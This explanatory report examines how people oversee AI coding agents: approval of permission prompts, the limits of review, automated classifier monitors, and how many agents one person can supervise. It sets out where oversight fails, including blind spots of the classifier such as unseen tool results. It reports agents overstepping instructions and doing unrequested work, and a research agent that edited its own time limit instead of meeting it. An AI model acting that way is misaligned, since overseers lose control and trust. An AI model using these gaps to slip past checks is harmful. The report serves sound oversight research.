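| Time | What she can check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| At a glance, up to about 3 seconds | Something looks wrong on a familiar kind of screen, though she may not know where | Data for radiologists; inference for overseers |
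| | The command is one she knows, and it deletes, sends or pays for something | Inference from studies of expert recognition |
| | The step has nothing to do with the task | Inference, since she set the task herself |
| About half a minute | The full path or address, if the screen shows it, lies inside the permitted area | Inference from reading speed |
| | A plan of about 100 words contains no step she would not expect | Inference from reading speed |
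| | One fact that she can look up with a single command, such as the number of waiting messages | Inference |
| Minutes or hours | What the waiting messages are, and whether a copy of them exists | Inference; perhaps five minutes |
| | A change of 600 lines does what it should, as far as reading can show | Inference from review guidelines; about two hours |
| | The agent's account agrees with a log of 7,230 words | Calculation from a real log; half an hour for the reading alone |
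| Not by looking | The program works when customers use it | Inference; she has to run it |
| | A backup will restore the data | Inference; she has to restore it somewhere safe |
| | A convincing explanation is true | Data from experiments with AI predictions; inference for agents' requests |
| | An action is safe because nothing about it looked wrong | Data for radiologists; inference for overseers |

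The developer had four questions about the command that empties the message queue. She can find out which server it targets in about half a minute, or sooner if the prompt shows the server's name. She can count the waiting messages just as quickly, but needs several minutes to find out whether they include password resets. Looking for a backup also takes several minutes, and only a trial restoration would prove that it works. She may think of a narrower command at once if she has already considered how to remove the duplicates herself, but she would still need time to compare the two. In three seconds, she can see that the command deletes messages but not which ones, so she should leave the prompt unanswered until she has checked.

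## Why do people approve dangerous actions they were asked to check?

An overseer has to notice that a command is suspicious before she can check it. In an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026, people only had to notice that a command was plainly dangerous, and about six in seven approved it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

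The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in auto mode, blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how much the refusals and blocks overlapped, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
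| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers would have refused about 16 of them if they had refused these at the same rate as the rest. The commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to catch too, though six refusals are weak evidence.

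Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither number proves much by itself, because if 1% of actions are bad, an overseer who never makes a mistake will approve 99% of all actions.

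Many users decide in advance not to check some of an agent's actions. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned permission prompts off or told the product to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents mishandling files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. One such prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

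### How far the result carries over

Testers in a practice environment have little to lose. Some may have reasoned that no command there could hurt anyone, and that refusing one would delay work they were paid to finish. The developer has a much better reason to read the prompt, because the receipt template on the disk is uncommitted and could be lost.

She also knows what she asked for, which may matter more. In an earlier article, Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the classifier had let through and found that in most cases it had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who wrote "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, had not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. The person who wrote the request is better placed to catch that mistake than a tester working on someone else's project, so the six extra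 catches may understate what a project's owner would add. In the same article, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

Anthropic has some evidence from real projects. Its safety systems flagged some sessions from May and June 2026, and serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in what they were working on.

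Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the experiment measures the group's catch rate but not any individual's. The result could mean that a seventh of the testers were always careful, or that all of them were careful a seventh of the time. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different testers, and Anthropic does not report whether it assigned the timing at random. The most serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts.

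Anthropic sells Claude Code and was explaining why it had made the classifier the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepted that constant approval wears people out, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims and pointed out that 11% of the commands still got through. The classifier's score depends heavily on the test. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an earlier version missed 81% in a stress test built around tasks such as cleaning up branches and cancelling jobs.

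These objections give more reason to doubt the comparison than to think people check commands well. Even if people working on their own projects caught dangerous commands four times as often as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half of them.

### When approving nearly everything is the best policy

An overseer can be good at telling bad actions from harmless ones and still approve most of the bad ones. Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ used for the radiologists, explains how this can happen.

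Suppose each prompt gives the overseer an impression of danger, which a single number x can represent. Harmless actions produce impressions that follow a bell curve centred on 0. Bad actions produce the same curve centred on d′, so a larger d′ means less overlap. She stops an action when x is above a cutoff, k. The best cutoff depends on three more quantities:

- p is the base rate.
- M is the cost of a miss, approving a bad action.
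- F is the cost of a false alarm.

She should stop an action when the expected cost of approving it is higher than the expected cost of stopping it:

(chance that it is bad, given x) × M > (chance that it is harmless, given x) × F

Before she looks, the odds that an action is bad are p to 1 − p. Her impression multiplies those odds by L(x), which is how many times more often bad actions produce that impression than harmless ones do. She should therefore stop when:

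L(x) > (1 − p)/p × F/M

L(x) is the height of the bad curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve:

L(x) = e^(−(x − d′)²/2) / e^(−x²/2) = e^(d′x − d′²/2)

Setting this equal to the right-hand side of the rule and taking logarithms gives the best cutoff:

k = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p × F/M] / d′

Suppose d′ is 2, the base rate is 1%, and the two errors are equally serious. Then (1 − p)/p × F/M is 99, whose logarithm is 4.60, so k = 1 + 4.60/2 = 3.30. Only 0.05% of harmless actions give an impression above 3.30. The curve for bad actions is centred on 2, so the cutoff is 1.30 above its middle, and about 10% of bad actions exceed it.

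If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its severity exactly offsets the rarity of bad actions. The product becomes 1, its logarithm is 0, and k falls to 1. The overseer then catches 84% of bad actions and stops 16% of harmless ones.

| Per 10,000 actions, 100 of them bad | Bad actions caught | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 |
| Best cutoff when both errors cost the same | 10 | 5 |
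| Best cutoff when a miss costs 99 times as much | 84 | about 1,570 |

The overseer is equally skilled in the last two rows, but in the last one she catches eight times as many bad actions. About 19 of every 20 actions she stops there are harmless, and few people would keep stopping so many harmless actions on a working day. Needless stops also delay her own work, while a bad action she misses may hurt only a customer, so a cutoff that suits her can be far too lenient for her employer.

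Testers who faced no consequences for missing a dangerous command had even less reason to refuse. But rarity and low stakes easily explain the result only if the dangerous commands were fairly hard to recognise. With a d′ of 4, where dangerous and safe actions are easy to tell apart, the best cutoff when misses and false alarms are equally bad still catches 80% of the dangerous ones. If the commands were as obvious as Anthropic thought, many testers either did not read them or did not care.

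We can't tell from the catch rate alone why testers approve dangerous commands. A tester with a d′ of 2 who refused one harmless prompt in 1,000 would catch about 14% of dangerous commands, as would one with a d′ of only 0.8 who refused three in 100, the overall refusal rate in ordinary use. A tester who read only one prompt in seven but judged it perfectly would also catch about 14%. Counting the harmless prompts that testers refused would help distinguish these cases.

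*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that people caught 60% of the overreaching actions and also stopped about 6% of the actions the task required, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.8. But seven of the 18 actions they saw were overreach. If only 1% had been overreach and both errors had been equally serious, the best cutoff for people with that d′ would have caught about 5% of the overreaching actions. So the gap between 60% there and 14% in Anthropic's experiment need not mean that one group was more careful.

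However, the two experiments differed in other ways. Participants in the first had no background in software, and they judged everyday actions described in plain language. Some of their approvals were probably deliberate. Thirty of 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to, but only seven let it announce the trip publicly.

### Rare targets

People change their cutoff for reporting something when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of images did.

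*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. The data did not show a smaller shift among professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers. Shifts tended to be larger in smaller studies, which may have inflated the average.

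In a hospital study, radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the cases had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 added cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so radiologists were able to see those seven.

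The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the test), as would be expected if they used a stricter cutoff there, though that difference could be due to chance. Rarity was not the only difference between the settings, because the radiologists knew that the second was a test. But they believed real patients depended on them in the clinic, which ought to have made them more careful there.

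Some bad actions are far rarer than others. An overseer might see a slightly excessive file edit every week, but a command that wipes a live database only once in her career. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) analyzed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

Some of these misses happen after the person has seen the target. Madhavan (2013) describes research in which many people knew a target was there but had become so used to answering "no" that they answered too fast. An overseer could likewise approve a command and understand it a moment later. Haste is probably not the whole explanation, though. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to get people to miss fewer rare targets, including slowing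 their responses and having them search in pairs. Only practice with bursts of frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and it also led to more false alarms. However, Caruso and colleagues cite work in which a forced delay did weaken the shift toward answering "no".

Feedback can also make matters worse. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, probably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people who classify items one at a time sometimes shift the other way, counting milder items as bad as bad ones become rarer. For an overseer, approvals that turn out to be harmless may have the same effect as feedback after every answer, which is consistent with the testers' falling refusal rate.

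Higher stakes help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. When reward and frequency favoured different targets, frequency had the stronger effect. Telling overseers that a miss would be very harmful may therefore move their cutoff less than it should under the formula.

### Attention over a long session

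In classic experiments on sustained attention, people watch for a signal that lasts a second or two at most, so they can miss it if they are distracted for a moment. A permission prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. Studies of baggage screeners are a closer comparison, because in some kinds of screening the X-ray image also stays on the screen until the screener responds.

European rules let airport screeners review X-ray images for 20 minutes at a time before they must take a ten-minute break or switch tasks. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) studied how time and workload affected screeners at work over four months. CASRA (2023), a Swiss group that studies airport security, suggests in a newsletter on the research that 30 to 40 minutes is feasible if screeners can stop early when their concentration fades. In an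 earlier test, *Effects of time on task, breaks, and target prevalence on screener performance*, security officers kept up their performance for an hour, and those who took breaks did no better than those who didn't. The officers' tendency to answer one way or the other did shift, but near the beginning.

If the testers were like these officers, their refusal rate fell more because they became less ready to refuse than because they were exhausted. But the officers' only job was to look for threats, while the testers were interrupted by the prompts as they coded. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else.

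### Prompts that all look alike

Habituation means responding less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Unlike tiredness, it may persist after rest, though a person who ignores a familiar warning may still notice one that looks new. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The true share is probably higher, since few people like to admit this. One developer they interviewed had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

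Of the same practitioners, 63.6% said they checked unexpected requests more closely, and 76.6% said this of requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If so, a dangerous command should break the habit, but it seldom did among Anthropic's testers. The two groups were different people and the practitioners were describing their own behavior, which could partly explain the difference. But a simpler explanation may be that overseers have to read a request to notice that it is unexpected, and habituation stops them from reading.

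### Trusting the agent

People may also approve a command because an AI system proposed it. This is automation bias, which Europe's AI Act tells overseers to remain aware of. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was wrong and visibly failed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it was wrong but passed, although the instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

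Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result, or 39%. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that their solution met every requirement at four or five out of five. Rarity is a poor explanation for the misses, because a third of the tasks had a hidden defect and another third had a visible one. Participants seem to have accepted a passing check as proof. Some defects were also hard to find, since the success rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

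The preceding task also seemed to affect whether participants fixed a hidden defect. When the defect came straight after a visible failure, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. If that pattern holds in larger groups, a single good result from the agent is enough to undo the caution that a visible failure creates. However, participants were reviewing finished code for minutes at a time. They also never reviewed the same code under a human colleague's name, so the experiment cannot show how much of their trust was specific to a machine.

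### Telling the explanations apart

Anthropic's testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session. Tiredness and habits formed during the session can explain only the rise of 12 percentage points after that, so they were minor causes in this experiment. Habit may have mattered more if many testers were already used to approving commands from using such tools at work. The experiment provides much less evidence about the other causes, because it did not vary them.

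| Possible cause | What the experiment shows | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands are rare | Little, because every tester saw only one | Show some testers ten and others one |
| Attention declines | Refusals fell over the session, but were few from the start | Give some testers a rest before the planted prompt |
| Prompts become habitual | The same fall fits this too | Change the prompt's appearance for some testers |
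| People defer to the agent | Nothing, because every request came from an agent | Tell some testers that a junior colleague wrote the command |
| A miss costs the tester nothing | Nothing, because the stakes were the same for everyone | Pay some testers for each dangerous command they stop |

All five comparisons would need a count of refused harmless prompts to show whether testers had become better at recognising danger or just more willing to refuse. Testers who were more willing to refuse would stop more commands of both kinds, while those who were better at recognising danger could stop more dangerous commands without stopping more harmless ones.

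The causes can also reinforce one another. Because bad actions are rare, most prompts are for harmless ones, so approval becomes a habit and the agent builds a good record. Removing one cause might therefore prevent more misses than that cause produces on its own, or it might prevent fewer because the remaining causes still lead people to approve the same actions.

### Would more expert reviewers do better?

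Knowing the subject helps reviewers catch problems. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures mean little, but the trend is what one would expect. By the formula, if 1% of actions are bad and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, raising a reviewer's skill (d′) from 2 to 3 lifts the best possible catch rate from 10% to 49%, with barely more false alarms.

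In the same study, however, experience with agentic tools made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) likewise report in *When experience does not promote expertise* that security professionals fail to detect rare fake IDs.

Reviewing code carefully, or knowing the risks of agents, may do little to stop people from approving actions without checking them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% did this, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier use of agents doesn't seem to explain this gap, which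 remained after the analysis accounted for how often and how long people had used them. For most types of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did. These results are self-reported, and the more reflective developers may simply have been more honest.

Experts would therefore probably catch more than Anthropic's testers did, but the radiologists had years of training and still missed 30% of the cancers when cancer was rare. The best reviewer for the command that empties the message queue is probably someone who knows which messages use that queue, even if she has answered far fewer prompts than her colleagues.

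## At which points in an agent's work should a person decide?

A developer who knows what the message queue holds could use that knowledge when the agent proposes its plan, when it asks to run a command, while it works, or after it finishes. She doesn't have time to check carefully at all of these points. Several studies describe how people who use agents every day choose among them.

### What practised overseers do

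Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked with agents daily, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. They talked most about reviewing finished work. Some prepared carefully, for instance by listing things the agent must never delete, while others kept the default settings. Many put effort into planning by questioning the agent's drafts, splitting large tasks into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes writing the hardest part of the code themselves. One developer had learned to stay involved because an agent had made an important technical decision, forgotten it hours later and decided differently in another part of the project.

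The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched an agent at work, and most did not make a point of reading its reasoning. Instead, they relied on cues such as an unusually long run or a conversation with too many turns. One said that after half an hour or an hour, an agent starts doing things nobody asked for. Correcting it at that stage often failed, so another developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the developers could skip live monitoring because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, their practice is a poor guide to overseeing agents that run overnight.

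The developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed results:

- They treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent had done, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They relied on passing tests instead of reading the code.
- They skimmed summaries, file names and explanations, expecting any problem to stand out.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One released a feature in Go, a programming language that was new to the developer a month earlier, because every line "looked legit".

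Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a similar move away from step-by-step approval among a much larger group, before auto mode became the default. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

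The computational biologists whom Passi and Singh observed did not watch their agents continuously either. They set a task, let the agent run, and examined the output and logs afterwards. They put much of their effort into the instructions. A sparse prompt left the agent to choose its own method, while a detailed one could give away so much of the solution that success proved little. In a small trial, the agent did slightly better with the detailed prompt but cost more to run. The lead researcher also saw an advantage in methods he could check by eye. For example, to decide when a fly's leg was moving, an agent could use a trained classifier, which could take more information into account, or a simple speed threshold, which he could see as a line on a graph.

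### Expertise or economy of effort?

Both an expert overseer and a tired one may check less than a beginner. An expert should still check closely where errors are likely or would be serious, while someone who only wants to save effort will skip the checks that take longest.

Some overseers seem to choose their checks skillfully. One developer in the interviews read every line of code that would join a larger system, but let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes similar choices at companies that use Claude Code. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto switches out of auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same for reviews that will go to other teams. Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, but the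 engineers' choices are sensible, because a message to a colleague and a change to a live system are both hard to take back.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) also suggests that people who delegate more can be better at recovering from trouble. In about 400,000 sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Users whom an AI model rated as experts in the task set off about 12 agent actions per prompt, compared with five for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. However, the model based its ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and on who corrected whom, so people who oversaw their agents well were more likely to be rated as experts.

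Other habits look more like ways to save effort. Klein's experts slow down on unfamiliar cases, but the developers who trusted agents on unfamiliar subjects checked that work less. Salerno and colleagues found that 42.1% of the practitioners they surveyed sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. One interviewee described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver. People may not notice that they are doing this. A regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that, when very busy, "I might not even realize" it.

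The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret. A person who approves each action has less reason to interrupt, so interruptions should become more common once she stops approving each one, even if her judgement stays the same. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions may also have always differed from those who gave up earlier. The figures do not measure how many interruptions prevented an error.

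Dhanorkar and her co-author Passi at first disagreed about whether the four shortcuts were risky habits or ways of coping. In their paper, they call them "not lazy shortcuts but necessary adaptations", although people can still miss errors when they use a necessary shortcut. Overseers seem to show some expertise in deciding what deserves attention when the work is familiar, but mostly to be saving effort when it is unfamiliar or they are under pressure. To settle the question, researchers would have to count the bad actions that experienced and new users catch, and none of these studies did.

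### Five points at which to decide

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that an overseer's information and workload depend on the point at which she decides. The entries below are based on what she can see at each point and what the agent has already done by then.

| Where she decides | What she can recognise | Can the harm still be undone? |
|---|---|---|
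| Every action | A destructive command, or a wrong target if the prompt shows it | It hasn't happened yet, and refusing prevents it |
| The plan | A misunderstood request, a missing limit, a step she would never take | The real work hasn't started |
| Exceptions from an automated check | Whether she meant to allow this action | She can still refuse what the check held back, but not what it let through |
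| Interruption | A run that is too long, repetitive or off the task | She can prevent only what the agent has not yet done |
| The finished result | Whether it works and is what she wanted | Often for saved code; not for sent messages |

### Every action

Having people approve every action stopped the most overreach in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a controlled comparison in which 113 people supervised the same simulated day of everyday tasks. People who approved each action stopped 60% of the overreach, and an automated reviewer stopped 54%. A third group first wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, and stopped 40%.

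The rules did little because people mostly put off the decisions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them as prompts, which they often approved. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's approval. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included. The three designs differed in several ways, so it is unclear from the study why the rule-writers approved more.

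This is weak evidence for asking a person about every action in ordinary coding. It covers only 18 actions, seven of which were overreach, whereas ordinary coding involves far more prompts, and few are dangerous.

Single-action approval may be better reserved for actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An overseer asked to approve only these would see eight of every thousand actions. However, the estimate relies on an AI model that classified each action, and software won't always recognise an irreversible action in advance. Reversible actions can also do lasting harm if nobody notices them in time.

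Some products already reserve prompts in roughly this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes three levels of safeguard in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can also hand an action back so that a person can change its details. The developer could then edit the command that empties the queue so that it deletes only the duplicate messages, which a yes-or-no prompt doesn't allow.

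### The plan

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, and takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, but a higher rejection rate does not show that they judge plans better.

One reason is that a plan contains many steps. Suppose people object to each step as often as they refuse a single action, 3% of the time, and reject the whole plan if they object to any step. If the objections are independent, they will accept about 61% of 16-step plans (0.97¹⁶) and reject the other 39%, even if they check each step no more carefully than a permission prompt.

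Rejecting a plan can also mean something different from refusing a command. A developer may send back a harmless plan because she prefers another approach or has thought of an extra test. Plans that need changes are probably more common than commands that need blocking. A fair comparison of plan review and command approval would need catch rates and false-alarm rates for both, and Anthropic's figures include neither.

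There are still good reasons to spend more time reviewing the plan. The overseer knows what she asked for, so she can compare the outline with what she expected. She can usually take several minutes without holding up work in progress, and correcting a misunderstanding at this stage prevents every step that would have followed from it. People also seem to have the most to contribute here, since they already make most of the planning decisions.

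*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes, however, that a person approving a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a later command. For example, a person might approve a plan to clear the test queue, but the agent's command might then name the live queue.

Agents also depart from their plans. Passi and Singh recount a failure of the AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Nobody reading a sensible plan beforehand would have foreseen this. The developers who treat a plan as a record of the work would also miss it afterwards, unless they compared the plan with what the system had changed.

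### Exceptions from an automated check

Auto mode in Claude Code tries to leave the person only the unusual cases. Anthropic describes three tiers:

1. The agent can read and search files freely, and do anything that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. It can edit files inside the project, because people can review those edits later in a system such as git, though git cannot restore work it never stored.
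3. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the same material again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests, the quick stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions, raising the share missed from 6.6% to 17% among 52 real cases of overreach.

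The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also does not see most tool results, so if an agent asks to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic has since made an exception for commands such as `git reset --hard`, for which the classifier now sees a list of files with uncommitted changes. That list would include the developer's receipt template.

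When an action is blocked, the decision usually stays with the agent, which receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the person. If the agent is running without an interactive screen, no one can answer, so the process ends.

These limits are a reasonable alarm for a session that keeps going wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 mistaken blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, although an agent that keeps retrying the same harmless action could reach the limit much sooner. The limits do not help with a single dangerous action that the classifier allows, because nothing alerts the overseer to it.

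An automated check could instead send every action it blocks to a person. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are bad and the check has the error rates above. It would block 83 bad actions and about 40 harmless ones, so the person would see about 123 prompts, two-thirds of them justified. Bad actions would no longer be rare among those prompts, which would remove a major reason for approving nearly everything. The other 17 bad actions would go ahead without review. These numbers are rough because Anthropic measured the two error rates on different sets of actions.

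The user's main contribution as overseer here is knowing what she meant, because most of the classifier's misses came from wrongly classing an action as one she had agreed to. She can correct this mistake only if the action reaches her, but actions classed as agreed to are not sent to her.

Agents can also raise exceptions themselves. In Anthropic's February data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About a third of its stops offered a choice between approaches. These questions are useful when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but the agent that used one fruit fly to represent the whole group went ahead without asking.

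### Interruption

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in Anthropic's February data, which leaves little opportunity to interrupt. An overseer who has switched to her email may look back after the agent has finished. About one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, and some runs are now much longer. The engineer at Nuro told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., when nobody was likely to be watching. Live supervision is therefore most useful for runs that are long enough for someone to notice a problem and short enough for them to keep watching.

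*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites containing dark patterns, designs that manipulate users into choices such as accepting hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised the agent, and they sometimes avoided it without identifying it. But supervision narrowed their attention, increased their mental workload and left them feeling less in control. They had to divide their attention because the screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions.

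Passi and Singh argue that a pause button is useful only if the overseer can tell when to press it. She could prepare by noting beforehand how long the task should take and which files the agent should touch. If a fix to order emails was still running after 20 minutes, or had reached the payment code, she would then see that it had gone beyond what she expected.

Stopping is not always safe either. If she interrupts a database migration after it has renamed the email address column but before the new program is running, the shop will keep rejecting orders. She needs to decide about this kind of work before it starts, or know at which points it is safe to stop.

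### The finished result

At the end, the overseer can run the program and see whether customers receive one confirmation instead of two. This test is better evidence than anything in the plan, and for unreleased code it usually comes early enough. But the overseer may have to restart the review after each correction. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they asked an agent to fix one problem, they had to reread everything in case the agent had changed something else.

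If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls the request "notification rather than control".

The developer with the duplicate confirmations could therefore divide her attention according to what she can recognise and what she could undo. She blocks access to the live customer database before the agent starts. She then spends several minutes reading the plan, and when she reaches the step that clears the queue, she should ask what else the queue holds. An automated check can handle the edits and test runs, provided she has committed her own work first. She decides herself whether to clear the queue, because she may not be able to recover deleted messages, and she tests the finished fix before releasing it. No study has tested this combination, but it uses each check where it has a reasonable chance of working.

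### How many agents can one person oversee?

Many overseers now run several agents at once. The engineer at Nuro usually has three or four sessions open. Robotics researchers have studied this problem since the early 2000s, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used the title word for the number of robots that one person can control at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

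FO = NT/IT + 1

- FO is the fan-out.
- NT, or neglect time, is how long a robot can work acceptably while the person ignores it.
- IT, or interaction time, is how long each intervention takes.

Suppose each of the developer's agents can work alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of her time. The fan-out is 9/3 + 1, or 4. The "plus one" is the agent that has her attention while the other three work. By the time she has dealt with those three, the first needs her again.

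This is an upper limit that assumes the agents take turns perfectly. In practice, two may need her at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a coding agent that stops to ask which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, while another agent working for the same person also needs an answer. If an agent asks a question it could have answered from material it already had, it may delay a question that only the person can settle.

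Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time, WT, to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each agent waits an average of three minutes before the developer attends to it, her fan-out falls from 4 to 9/(3 + 3) + 1, or 2.5.

In a simulation that tested the effect of waiting, each of 12 people supervised four military drones. A drone waited 35 seconds on average when the person was busy with another one, and more than four minutes when the person had not noticed that it needed help. Including these delays lowered the predicted fan-out (the number of drones one person can supervise) by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest drop was in the most automated version, where the computer armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

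Coding agents that stop at a permission prompt at least show that they are waiting. An agent that misunderstands the task and carries on doesn't signal that it needs attention, and the drone experiment suggests that the delay before a person notices can be the longest kind.

At the limit of four agents, the developer would have no spare time in each 12-minute cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Even three agents would keep her busy 75% of the time, while two would keep her busy 50% of the time.

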